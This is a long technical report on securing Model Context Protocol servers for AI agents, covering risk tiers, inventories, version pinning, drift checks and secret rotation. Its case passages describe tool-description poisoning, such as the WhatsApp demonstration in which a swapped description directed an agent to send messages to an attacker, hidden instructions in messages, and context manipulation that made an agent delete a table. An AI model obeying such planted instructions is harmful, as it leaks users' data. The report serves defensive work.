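For the table, suppose that each scheme applied to the staff who want to connect an agent to servers A, B and C.

| Server | NSA | Maryland, May 2026 | Maryland, September 2026 | Defra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: published statistics | Group with other public-data tools | Refused: no OAuth | Tier 2, but fails its authentication rule | Refused: not in the trial |
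| B: internal documents | Separate from public-data tools; local instance | OAuth and audit logs | Tier 2, or Tier 3 if it holds personnel records | Refused: self-built |
| C: benefit cases | Strict access control; local instance | OAuth, risk assessment and human oversight | Tier 3 | Refused: self-built and holds personal data |

Maryland's scheme puts server A in Tier 2 because it is remote and read-only, but Tier 2 requires OAuth or a managed key, and server A has no login. The revised card exempts members of the public who use the state's public websites, but it has no similar exemption for state staff. Read literally, the card would also exclude the French open-data server, which needs no key. The NSA's zones handle server A better because they allow a group for public data. A scheme for general use needs a tier for remote servers with no login, limited to servers whose credentials give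 access to nothing confidential.

Server B's tier depends on what its index contains. Project plans and meeting notes are Level 2 on Maryland's scale, but salary reviews are personnel records and therefore Level 3. A single folder of salary reviews puts the whole server in Tier 3. The company could keep the general documents in Tier 2 by moving personnel files to a second server with its own credential, but only if the first server's account can no longer open those files. Broadcom's *MCP Security Adoption Guide* (2026) grades servers by whether everyone, a group or one user may see the data, so it would also treat the two collections differently.

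Server C gets the strictest treatment everywhere. It qualifies for Maryland's Tier 3 both because it writes data and because it holds Level 3 data. OAuth would not stop a hidden instruction from making a caseworker's agent change a claimant's bank account. The original Maryland card addressed this risk more directly by requiring human oversight of any agent action on Level 3 data. The revised card tells users to read confirmation prompts carefully and decline if anything is unclear.

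### A read-only server with an over-privileged key

A company's server for sales reports might have tools that only read data but a key that gives administrator rights over the database. Ma and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a similar server. Its ordinary reporting query worked as expected, but when they manipulated the context, the workflow selected an administrative operation. The database accepted the key and deleted a table of users' names and email addresses.

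Restrictions in the server's own code may not prevent this. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed a flaw in its Postgres MCP server in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026). The server checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so an attacker's text could change data despite the read-only limit. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, described a similar weakness in another Postgres MCP server. That server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, but a query could end the transaction and run more commands outside it. Even servers from established vendors can have such flaws. Defra's longer guidance lists AWS's collection of MCP servers as approved.

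Maryland's tiers could lead to the wrong controls here. A reviewer who relied on the tool labels would put the sales server in Tier 2, although the card's separate requirement for minimum permissions should reveal the problem. Moving the server to Tier 3 would strengthen the login but would not reduce the key's permissions. In the AWS case, the attacker's text arrives when an authenticated user interacts with the server, so OAuth would not block it.

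Under the five-step procedure, the server belongs in the administrator-access tier as long as it has that key. The company can lower the tier by replacing the key with a database account that can only read the tables the reports need. AWS calls a minimal-privilege account the strongest control because the database enforces the limit on every query.

### A local server that calls a remote service

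Shi and colleagues found a tool whose description offered to convert a "local PDF file" with text recognition, but whose code uploaded the file to an external service. The tool's server runs on the user's machine, so someone who follows the NSA's preference for local servers might choose it for confidential documents. The NSA also recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections, which could block the upload if the organisation has not allowed the service's address.

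Maryland explicitly addresses the case of a local server that calls an external service. The outbound call rules out Tier 1, and the tool probably does not count as read-only because it sends files out. With health records in the PDFs it sends, the server belongs in Tier 3 regardless. OAuth then makes sense only for the connection to the external service, since the local program has no remote caller. If the service accepts only a static key, the state cannot approve the server for those records, whatever the business need.

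A reviewer first has to discover the upload, which the description conceals. Reading the code would reveal it, as would running the server on an isolated machine with a harmless test file and recording which addresses it contacts. Defra's rule is simpler to apply because it excludes community and self-built servers unless the department has approved them, but it also excludes converters that do work locally.

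### Graded rules or one rule for all

If one rule covers every server, nobody can put a server in the wrong tier, and the rule still applies when a server changes. For example, if all servers need OAuth, a weather server already requires a login when someone connects it to personal data. Under tiered rules, somebody has to notice the change and move the server to a stricter tier.

A single strict rule, however, restricts every server as tightly as the riskiest one. Maryland's original card would have kept state staff from using server A, even though its figures are public. Rogers and Silva warn that excessive protection can use up resources and reduce transparency and access. Under a strict rule, staff may also be tempted to install unapproved servers, which nobody reviews.

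Rating a server too low can do much more harm than rating it too high. If a reviewer rates server A too high, its users need accounts and some may give up. Rating server C too low could expose claimants' health details, and correcting the rating later would not make them private again. This difference justifies Maryland's default to the top tier when the evidence is unclear.

Many tools have no labels, so the default may affect many harmless servers. Trofimov and Novikov counted unlabelled tools, not servers that would fail a review, so the number affected is unknown. Vendors can reduce that number by labelling their tools and giving reviewers a way to test them.

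Maryland varies authentication by tier but sets common requirements for all servers, which is a good compromise. In every tier, a server must come from a reputable publisher or a verified open-source project, have signed code and minimum permissions, and pass a check for known vulnerabilities. Tool poisoning and forged requests threaten public-data servers too, so a low tier should not exempt a server from these checks.

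Each server needs a data level as well as a tier. Bhatt states that a tier determines only the authentication requirement and has "no bearing on the data-classification controls", although the card's logging rules also vary by tier. For example, a server that publishes official notices is in Tier 3 because it writes, but its data is Level 1. A server that only reads tax records is also in Tier 3, and its data is Level 4, which Maryland's data policy requires the state to encrypt in storage and in transit. Both servers need OAuth, but only the tax server needs that encryption and a legal check on who may see each record.

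## Keeping an inventory and tracking versions

A tier applies only to the server that the reviewer examined. If a developer connects an agent to an unreviewed server, or a publisher changes an approved one, the organisation's controls may not match what the server can do. To detect either case, the organisation needs an inventory of its servers with enough detail to tell whether each one is still the server that somebody approved.

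The NSA recommends that the inventory cover all deployed MCP agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known security concerns, so that staff can respond quickly to newly disclosed flaws. Microsoft keeps a "living catalog" of servers for its own use and stresses clear ownership. An organisation that approves servers one by one, as Maryland does for its registry, can start its inventory from those approvals but still has to find out which servers are running.

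### What to record about each server

The table shows a record for server C, the benefit-case server, with invented details. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file or text. Changing even one character changes the hash.

| Field | What to record | Server C |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person who is responsible for the server and can switch it off | Head of case systems; the on-call engineer can also switch it off |
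| Publisher | Who wrote and released the code | The agency's own software team |
| Source | Where the code comes from and where the server runs | Internal code repository; runs at `cases.agency.example` in the agency's data centre |
| Exact version | Release number, hash of the installed package, versions of its libraries | 3.4.1; package hash `b71e…`; library list of 23 October 2026 |
| Tools | Each tool's name, what it can change, hash of the approved descriptions | `read_case` changes nothing; `update_case` changes addresses and bank accounts; hash `40ac…` |
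| Data class | The most sensitive data the server can reach | Sensitive: incomes, health details, bank accounts |
| Credentials held | The name of each credential and what it opens, but never the secret itself | Database account `case_agent`: reads case tables, writes two columns |
| Known flaws | Open and fixed flaws, with identifiers and dates | None open; installed the fixes for the TypeScript kit's October advisories on 23 October 2026 |
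| Review date | The last review, the next one and what would bring it forward | 12 November 2026; next by 12 February 2027, or when any field above changes |

The known-flaws field should list specific flaws, not a scanner's overall score. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of MCP servers as risky. The study's researchers judged those signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

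Searching vulnerability databases for the protocol's name doesn't work well either. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a February 2026 search of the US database for "MCP" that returned 116 entries, only 35 of which directly concerned open-source MCP servers. Searching for the exact names of the server's package and its libraries works better.

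Server A, which publishes statistics, can omit very little from its inventory entry. It can leave out the credentials field only if it holds no credentials, for example because it reads published tables from its own files. If it uses a database account, it needs the field, because it counts as a public-data server only as long as that account can read only public data. It can also omit a fixed date for its next review if every change triggers a review. It still needs the known-flaws field, because it may have SSRF or similar flaws.

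A consumer of somebody else's remote server usually can't see which code the server is running or which credentials it holds. The consumer should mark those fields "unknown" in its inventory and record the server's host name and a hash of its tool descriptions.

### Finding servers that nobody registered

The best place to start an inventory of local servers is the client configuration files. Embrace The Red's *MCP* describes how Claude reads its configuration file each time it starts, launches the server listed there and fetches its tool definitions. An organisation can collect these files from staff laptops. It can also list and check each machine's MCP servers with mcp-scan, an open-source tool that Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) recommends.

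This method misses agents whose developers wrote the server's address into their own code, web applications that store connections in an online account, and laptops that the organisation doesn't manage. The files also show what somebody set up, which may differ from what ran. An entry that names a package without a version doesn't show which release the client launched.

A network scan sends requests to a range of addresses and ports and checks which replies look like MCP. The NSA recommends scanning regularly for outdated versions, servers without logins, and installations that bypassed change control. Servers may change ports, so staff should compare each scan with the previous one.

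Scans from outside the organisation can also find MCP servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet in April 2026, four days after the company began looking for them. An organisation can check whether any of its addresses appear in such data.

A network scan can't find a server that communicates over standard input and output, because it opens no port. Scans from another machine also miss servers that listen only on their loopback address and servers on laptops that are off the network at the time. Exposed servers can also appear and disappear between scans.

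Web proxy and DNS records of outbound traffic can reveal remote servers that staff use and local servers that call online services. They usually show which machine contacted which host but not the message, because the traffic is encrypted. A host may run an MCP server alongside an ordinary website, so a connection to it doesn't prove that an agent made a tool call. Some agents run on another company's computers and connect to servers from there, so their connections don't appear in the organisation's proxy records.

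None of the three methods will find a local server that reads only local files on an unmanaged laptop. To prevent such installations, an organisation has to control how people install servers. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* suggests a central installation gateway in its summary of a list of MCP risks from the security non-profit OWASP.

### OX Security's analysis of 15,465 servers

A server in the inventory can still run somewhere the organisation doesn't expect. OX Security examined where public servers run and published the results in The Hacker News in October 2026 (*Welcome to the Jungle*). Its researchers took 15,465 servers from public MCP registries, reduced them to 5,095 unique host names and looked up where each name led. The published figures cover the hosts, not the servers' code or behaviour.

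The researchers found that 15.6% of the host names led to infrastructure outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Another 0.45% used consumer tunnelling services, which suggests those servers ran on personal machines. A further 2.3% no longer led anywhere, and six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

The expired domains are the most serious finding, although they affect only about one host in 850. A new owner of one of these domains would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server. An organisation can reduce this risk by regularly checking the host names in its inventory and removing any that have stopped working.

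Hosting a server outside the United States is not a security flaw, and a British department may be better off with one in London. China and Russia together account for less than 1% of the hosts. A server's address is also weak evidence of where data goes, since OX notes that an operator can later route the traffic elsewhere.

OX Security has a commercial interest in these results because it sells an application security platform, and its article is a partner contribution that promotes the full report and a webinar. The article gives the number of registries as five, but Muncaster (2026) names only three in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, so it is unclear exactly what the sample covers.

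The article also claims that the marketplaces have "no guardrails and no review", which goes further than OX Security's own evidence. In another of the company's tests, nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server, but GitHub's managed registry, one of the three that Muncaster names, blocked it.

### Why a version number is not enough

The publisher chooses the version number, and with a remote server, nothing guarantees that it matches the code that is running. OX points out that such a server can run code entirely different from the code in its public repository. The operator can replace the program at any time, and clients that connect to the same address will then get the new one.

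Drift is a change in a server's code, tools or descriptions after approval. Shen and colleagues list several ways an attacker can use it. A publisher can swap a tool's description, redirect the server's address or add a backdoor while the tools look the same. The server can also import a compromised library or change in small steps that each seem harmless.

MCP doesn't prevent a server from changing a tool after a user approves it, because the approval is tied to the tool's name. As *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains, the server can keep the name and change everything else about the tool.

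### The September 2026 census of silent drift

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers in the official MCP registry change what they advertise. The census covered all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and 72,606 version records published over the preceding eleven months. The analysis of changes included only the 8,900 servers with more than one version, because it required versions to compare.

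Kraishan compared each version's server description, packages and remote addresses with those of the next version, across 37,160 pairs. A change counted as "silent" if the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed, for instance when a publisher rewrote a description or moved a remote server to a different host.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
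| Any change in description, packages or remote addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Description changed | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Moves to a different host, which affected 370 servers, matter most for security. The client would see the same registry name but send its data to a different machine, and MCP would not notify the client of the change. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations and doesn't claim that they were malicious. A few publishers release many versions a day, and one released 1,159 in total, but limiting each server to 20 comparisons barely changed the result.

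The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any change to a description counts as silent, whether it corrects a typing error or alters the server's stated function. The percentages also exclude servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed something and 1.7% moved to a different host.

In another respect, the census understates drift. It compared the registry's summaries of whole servers. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, which include the descriptions a model reads, so the census could not detect changes to them. It also could not detect an operator replacing a remote server's code without publishing a new version.

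Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. Kraishan concludes that the median server had already changed on the day a user reviewed it. That seems too strong, because publishers may correct a new listing within hours, and a user who installs the server a month later would review the corrected version.

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for signs of security flaws. Among the servers with several versions, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity warning. However, only 165 of the 294 warnings that Kraishan checked by hand were correct, and no second person checked those judgements. The comparison also doesn't adjust for code size, and larger servers had more warnings. Frequent silent changes are therefore a reason to review a server sooner, but they don't show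 that it is unsafe. GitHub stars were an even weaker guide, with almost no correlation with a server's number of warnings.

The scan found no obvious tool poisoning, although it would miss disguised instructions. The census is therefore good evidence that listings change often, but not that attackers commonly change them.

### Pinning a server and checking it on each connection

An organisation can catch much of this drift in four steps:

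1. Pin the exact version. The client's configuration should name one release instead of "latest", and a lock file should fix the version of every library the server uses.
2. Hash what the reviewer approved. One hash covers the installed package. Another covers each tool's name, description, input schema and behaviour labels, with the tools in a fixed order so that reordering them doesn't cause a false alarm.
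3. Compare on each connection. The client, or a gateway in front of the server, should compute the hash of the tool list again before the model receives it. For a remote server, it should also check the host name.
4. Require new approval after any mismatch. Until someone has compared the old and new text, the changed tool should stay unavailable.

Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. An organisation may therefore need to do the third step, the comparison, in its own gateway.

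Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the kind of change that these steps should catch. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a server of their own with one tool. In the form that a client receives, the approved definition would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_fact_of_the_day",
  "description": "Get a random fact of the day.",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "properties": {} }
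}
```

When the server started a second time, the fact tool had the same name and empty argument list but a different description. The new description contained instructions to send any WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and to include the user's earlier messages. The agent didn't need to call the fact tool for the attack to work, because the description was already in its context. The confirmation window for the WhatsApp message appeared to show only "Hi", with the stolen text out of view.

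With the four steps in place, the client would have stored a hash of the approved definition. At the second start, the new definition's hash would not have matched, and the client would have withheld the tool before the model read its description. A reviewer would have seen that the new description of a random-fact tool contained instructions about WhatsApp messages, which is a reason to remove the server altogether, not only to reject the description.

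Pinning the version or hashing the code would not have caught this attack, because the program contained the switch from the start.

Comparing hashes shows only whether a tool's description has changed, so it can't detect a description that was already malicious when the reviewer approved it. The hash also doesn't cover tool results. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the attacker had no server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message with hidden instructions. The agent read the message through the trusted server and leaked the user's contacts.

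Reapproving a server should also cancel any standing permission it has. Muncaster reports an OX test in which a malicious server requested a harmless file through Claude Code and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour and that the model's ability to detect malicious content is not a security boundary. The test used an old model, Haiku 3.5, but a newer model would not change how the permission works.

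### A harmful update: postmark-mcp

The code of postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, changed while its tools looked the same. According to Snyk, the package first appeared on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, on 15 September 2025 and reached version 1.0.18 two days later. The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

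Comparing tool descriptions would not have revealed the change, but comparing hashes of the code would have. A consumer that had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the harmful line.

Checking with Postmark to fill in the publisher field accurately would have given users a reason to reject even the earlier, harmless versions of the package. Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

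The case also shows how unreliable version numbers can be. In the copy of release 1.0.18 that Snyk published, the package file listed the version as 1.0.14, and the program reported 1.0.0 to clients. An inventory built by querying the running server would have recorded the wrong version.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that about 20% were in active use and estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi, which sells a product to block such packages, also says the tool earned its users' trust over 15 versions, but by Snyk's dates those versions appeared within about two days.

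ThaiCERT dates the harmful version of postmark-mcp to 17 September, but the OSV vulnerability database did not list it until 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists no CVE number, the usual identifier for a software flaw. Staff who fill in the known-flaws field therefore have to check lists of malicious packages as well as CVE records.

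The developer deleted the package from npm, but copies already on users' machines kept sending the emails. An inventory with exact versions would have shown an organisation which machines to clean and which credentials to replace.

### An unpatched tool: CVE-2025-49596

A pinned version can become dangerous without being changed. MCP Inspector is an official tool for testing servers during development. Versions below 0.14.1 did not authenticate requests to the part of the tool that launches commands, so a malicious website could run programs on a developer's machine. NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), published on 13 June 2025, gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10.

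According to *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025), one researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March, and the security company Oligo reported it on 18 April. Ordinary users had no advisory to look up until the information became public. After that, a pinned older copy of MCP Inspector would still have passed every hash check, and only a lookup of known flaws would have shown that it needed an update.

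The Inspector is also easy to leave out of an inventory because it is a testing tool, not a server. The `mcp dev` command starts it automatically, so some developers may not know they are running it. Lumelsky notes that a developer may have one copy for the whole machine and others inside individual projects. Updating one copy does not fix the others.

Updating the pinned version to 0.14.1 would have helped only temporarily. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* lists a later flaw, fixed in version 0.16.6, that let an untrusted server run commands on the developer's machine.

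No single check would have caught all three problems:

| Check | WhatsApp demonstration | postmark-mcp | MCP Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Misses the switch | Blocks the harmful update | Keeps the flaw in place |
| Hash of the code | Misses the switch | Detects the change | Finds no change |
| Comparison of tool descriptions | Detects the switch | Finds no change | Finds no change |
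| Lookup of known flaws | Finds nothing | Detects it, but nine days late | Detects it once the record is public |

### When to hold a version and when to patch

Pinning delays every update, including those that fix flaws. A common compromise is to wait before installing a new version, so that other people have time to find problems. A two-week wait would have kept out the harmful version of postmark-mcp. But after the Inspector record appeared on 13 June, the same wait would have left developers exposed until 27 June, the day Lumelsky published details of the attack.

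Security fixes therefore need a faster route than ordinary updates, but they still need some review, because an attacker can call a malicious release a security fix. This review can be quick. For example, Snyk found only one notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp, and a reviewer comparing the two would have seen an unfamiliar email address.

The data class should determine how much review an update gets before installation. The periods below are suggestions and do not come from a standard.

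| Server | Ordinary update | Security fix | Serious flaw with no approved fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: public data | Install automatically after tests | Install automatically the same day | Switch off the affected tool |
| B: internal data | Wait two weeks, then approve | Approve within three days | Switch off the affected tool |
| C: sensitive data | Wait two weeks, then review the code changes and approve | Start the same review at once and aim to finish within a day | Switch off the server |

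On server A, the statistics office can usually undo a bad update by restoring the previous version and correcting the figures. Fast patching is therefore the better choice, as long as the server holds no keys to other data and can connect only to the addresses it needs.

On server C, a malicious update could copy every case record that staff open, and nobody could undo the disclosure. A known flaw could do the same damage, so the server should not keep running unpatched during a long review. The agency should switch it off and have caseworkers use the ordinary case system until the fix passes review. Because this may delay decisions for claimants, the agency should agree in advance who may switch the server off.

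A weather server on a developer's laptop needs the same update rules as server C if it can also read the developer's files and saved logins. Configuring the client to fetch the latest release at each start would be a mistake.

A consumer can't pin the version of a remote server that somebody else runs. The vendor decides when to update it, so both fixes and harmful changes can reach every customer quickly. The consumer can still check whether the host name or tool descriptions have changed each time it connects, and can ask for a contract that requires advance notice of changes. For sensitive data, the vendor's control over updates is a strong reason to follow the NSA's advice and run a local instance, where the consumer can review each version before installing it.

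## Storing and rotating secrets

A server's secrets must be stored where the server can read them. Anyone else who can read that location can use them too, often without being detected. The operator therefore has to decide which secrets the server needs, where to keep them and how soon a stolen one should stop working.

### The secrets in servers A, B and C

The caller's credential proves who is calling, and the server's credential lets the server access a data source, such as a database. A refresh token is a longer-lived secret that a client exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so the user doesn't have to log in again.

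| Server | Caller's credential | Server's credential for the data | Refresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: published statistics | None | An account that reads only published tables, or none if the server reads files | None |
| B: internal documents | The employee's access token | An account for the document index | In the employee's client |
| C: benefit cases | The caseworker's access token | The database account `case_agent` | In the caseworker's client |

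The statistics office can remove server A's last secret by exporting the published tables to files on the server's machine. An attacker who broke in could still alter the figures, but would find no database password.

The office might later issue free keys to count each user's calls and stop any one user from overloading the service. A thief with such a key could use up the owner's quota but could read only data that is already public. The password for `case_agent` gives access to claimants' records, so the agency would have to treat its theft as a possible data breach. A stolen rate-limit key does little harm only if it grants no other access, so the office shouldn't accept the same key for uploading new tables.

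A server that issues random keys can store only a hash of each key and compare it with the hash of the key a caller presents. A thief who copied the hashes would have no usable keys. The agency can't protect the `case_agent` password this way, because server C has to present the real password to the database.

Servers B and C don't need to store their callers' tokens, because each request carries the token again. The server can check it and discard it after replying. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients and servers to store tokens securely and forbids servers from passing a caller's token on to another service. If server B fetched documents from an outside service with each employee's rights, it would need a separate token for that service for each employee, and possibly a refresh token, all of which the company would have to protect.

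### Where to keep a secret

| Place | Who can read it | How a leak comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Everyone with a copy of the code, including its old versions | A scanner may find it when a developer uploads the code |
| Configuration file | Programs that run as the same user, backup services and sometimes other users | A scanner may find an uploaded copy; theft from the disk usually leaves no trace |
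| Environment variable | The server, programs it starts, administrators and often other programs of the same user | Rarely, because systems don't normally log who reads it |
| Secrets manager | Identities on an access list, the manager's administrators and the server after it fetches the secret | The manager logs each fetch, so an unusual one can raise an alert |

A secrets manager is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them only to approved programs or people. The other places in the table overlap more than their names suggest, because the environment variables of a local server often come from a configuration file. This invented entry starts a server for sales reports:

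```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "sales-reports": {
      "command": "sales-mcp",
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URI": "postgresql://reports:PASSWORD@db.example/sales"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server reads the password from its environment, but the password is also stored on disk in plain text, and every copy of the file includes it. Setup guides encourage this. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that the instructions for popular servers show API keys in the configuration file or in the command that starts the server, and that Postgres examples include complete connection strings.

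In April 2025, the security consultancy Trail of Bits found that every user account on a Mac could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists malware, cloud backups and file-reading flaws in unrelated programs as other ways for an attacker to get the keys stored there. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (May 2026) reports that many of the 14 AI tools it covers still keep credentials as plain text at predictable paths.

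Deleting a secret from one file may not remove it from the machine. GitGuardian analysed what the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches.

For a local server, Trail of Bits recommends storing secrets in the operating system's credential store, such as the macOS keychain, rather than in a plain-text file. This protects them in backups and from other users, although on some systems a program running as the same user can still request them.

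A secrets manager suits servers B and C better, but the server has to prove its identity to the manager. If it uses a static key stored in a file, anyone who steals that key can fetch the other secrets. Cloud providers remove the need for the file by giving the machine temporary keys through the metadata service, but an attacker who exploits an SSRF flaw in the server could obtain those keys and use them to read the secrets.

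GitGuardian also advises that clients hold the secrets and that servers request them at query time. That can work for a user's personal key to an online service. It would be a mistake for server C, because every caseworker's laptop would then hold the password to the case database.

A company that hosts servers for many customers stores their secrets in one place. Smithery, a registry that also hosts servers for its users, had a flaw in its build process that exposed an overprivileged token. GitGuardian, which found the flaw, reports that the token let it run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. In *Breaking MCP Server Hosting*, GitGuardian points out that users would otherwise have hosted these servers themselves, and one break-in would then have exposed far fewer users.

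Test systems need their own secrets. The blockchain infrastructure company Chainstack disclosed in November 2026 that an attacker had entered through a test environment and queried a production database. According to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026), an MCP server that required no login had administrator rights over the development cluster. The attacker later used compromised machine identities to reach parts of production and a VPN key to reach the database network. A development server whose credentials can be used to reach customer records needs the same protection as the production server.

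### How common static keys and leaked secrets are

The figures on static keys in Maryland's guidance match those in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study published on 15 October 2025 by Astrix, which sells security products for machine credentials. The researchers collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and downloaded each one's README, the page that introduces a project and explains its setup. They then had an LLM decide whether each repository contained a real server, which credentials the server used and how it received them.

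About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Servers received 79% of the API keys through environment variables.

The LLM could not identify the credential type for another 26.4% of servers. Even if all of those servers used OAuth, its share would be only about 35%, so static keys would still be more common. The count of 5,200 servers is less certain. Skverer reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real servers and puts the sample at 19% of an estimated 20,000 servers, or roughly 3,800. The sample also favoured repositories with many GitHub stars.

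The study mostly concerns the credentials servers use to reach other services, so it is weak evidence about how many servers check their own callers, which Maryland's authentication rules cover. It also predates the July 2026 revision of MCP by nine months.

In March 2026, GitGuardian reported finding 24,008 different secrets exposed during 2025 in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub. When it tested them, 2,117 (8.8%) worked. Some of the others may also work, because no automatic test exists for many passwords and private keys.

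The access that working secrets give matters more than their number. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a web summary, lists the five most common types. Keys for three web search and data-collection services, Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, made up 34% of the working secrets, and a thief could use them to run up the owner's bill. PostgreSQL connection strings made up 14%, or roughly 300, and each could give a stranger access to a database.

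GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

A model can use a database without receiving the password. It names a connection, such as `case-db`, and the server looks up the password and logs in. Hidden instructions can't make the model repeat a password it has never received, but they can still make it misuse the connection.

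Some tools break this rule during setup. Trail of Bits found a wrapper program, Superargs, that lets users type credentials into the chat so that the model can pass them to a server. The credentials then enter the conversation history, where a malicious server may obtain them. Cursor and Windsurf also saved conversations in files that other users of the machine could read.

A community-built server for the design tool Figma accepted the user's token through a tool call and then wrote it to a file that other users could read and, with some system settings, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace the token with one for their own account. The victim might then save confidential designs to that account without noticing.

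Tool results shouldn't expose secrets either. If server C can't reach its database, it should return a short error message without the connection string. Secrets are harder to keep out of server B's results because employees paste passwords into the documents it searches. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the secret leaks it recorded inside organisations in 2025 occurred only outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. It rated 56.7% of those as critical, compared with 43.7% of the leaks found only in code. The company should scan its documents for secrets before server B indexes them, and replace any working secret it finds. If it only removed the passage, anyone who had already copied the secret could still use it.

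Logs can also leak secrets. In a November 2026 breach at the web host DomainFactory, attackers had access to a reseller portal, and Cyberdine Systems' *DomainFactory-Angriff* reports that the logs contained passwords.

### How long a stolen secret works

Suppose that a key is valid for a period *L* and that a thief takes it at a random moment *t* in that period. The thief can use it for the remaining time, *L* − *t*. Because every moment is equally likely, the average is:

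(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ (*L* − *t*) d*t* = *L*/2

| Stolen secret | Average time it still works |
|---|---|
| Static key replaced every 30 days | 15 days |
| Access token that lasts one hour | 30 minutes |
| Refresh token that lasts 90 days, if the thief can use it | 45 days |
| Static key that nobody replaces | Until someone revokes it |

The 30-day key, which follows Maryland's rule for its middle tier, lasts 720 times as long as the one-hour token. If a thief could copy one case record per second, a stolen token would expose 1,800 records on average and a stolen key almost 1.3 million. A shorter lifetime limits the damage, but disclosing 1,800 benefit cases would still be a serious breach.

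The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The theft is equally likely at any moment. A thief who intercepts a token when the authorization service issues it gets the full hour.
- The old key stops working as soon as the new one replaces it. If both work for two days, the average for the 30-day key rises to 17 days.
- Nobody notices the theft and revokes the secret earlier.
- The thief can't return for the next secret. An attacker who stays inside the server can read every replacement.
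- The thief can't use a stolen refresh token. Otherwise the thief can keep getting new access tokens, and the one-hour limit means little.

MCP requires authorization services to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs such as desktop apps that can't keep a secret of their own. Each refresh token works only once, and the client gets a new one with every renewal. If a thief and the real client both present the same token, the second attempt reveals the theft, and the service can cancel the whole chain of tokens. The protection is weaker if the user has stopped using the application, because the real client may never make that second attempt.

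Regular rotation helps mostly against thefts that nobody notices, because early detection already limits how long a thief can use a static key. If staff always notice a theft after eight days and revoke the key, a thief can use an unrotated key for eight days. Rotating keys every 30 days reduces the average only to 6.9 days, because the key expires before the eighth day in only 27% of cases.

### Replacing a key without stopping the server

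Many organisations don't replace keys even after a leak. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. It explains that teams have copied the keys into build systems, container images and several code repositories, and fear that revoking them would break something. A four-step procedure reduces that risk:

1. Create a second key with the same permissions while the old one still works.
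2. Put the new key in the secrets manager and make every running copy of the server load it.
3. Check the data source's log for anything that still uses the old key, and correct it.
4. Revoke the old key and test that it fails.

Many databases allow only one password per account, so the agency could alternate between two accounts for server C. Some secrets managers can also create a temporary database account and delete it after an hour. The server's own credential then lasts only as long as an access token, and fewer old copies still work.

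Doppler's *How MCP servers handle data privacy and security* (2026) recommends that a server refuse to start if a required secret is missing. A failed rotation then shows up at startup rather than when a caseworker first tries to open a case. Doppler sells a secrets manager, but the advice works with any product.

After a known theft, the operator should revoke the old key first, even if this interrupts service. Stolen rate-limit keys for Server A can be replaced through the normal procedure, because they give no access to private data.

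### The Mittwald breach

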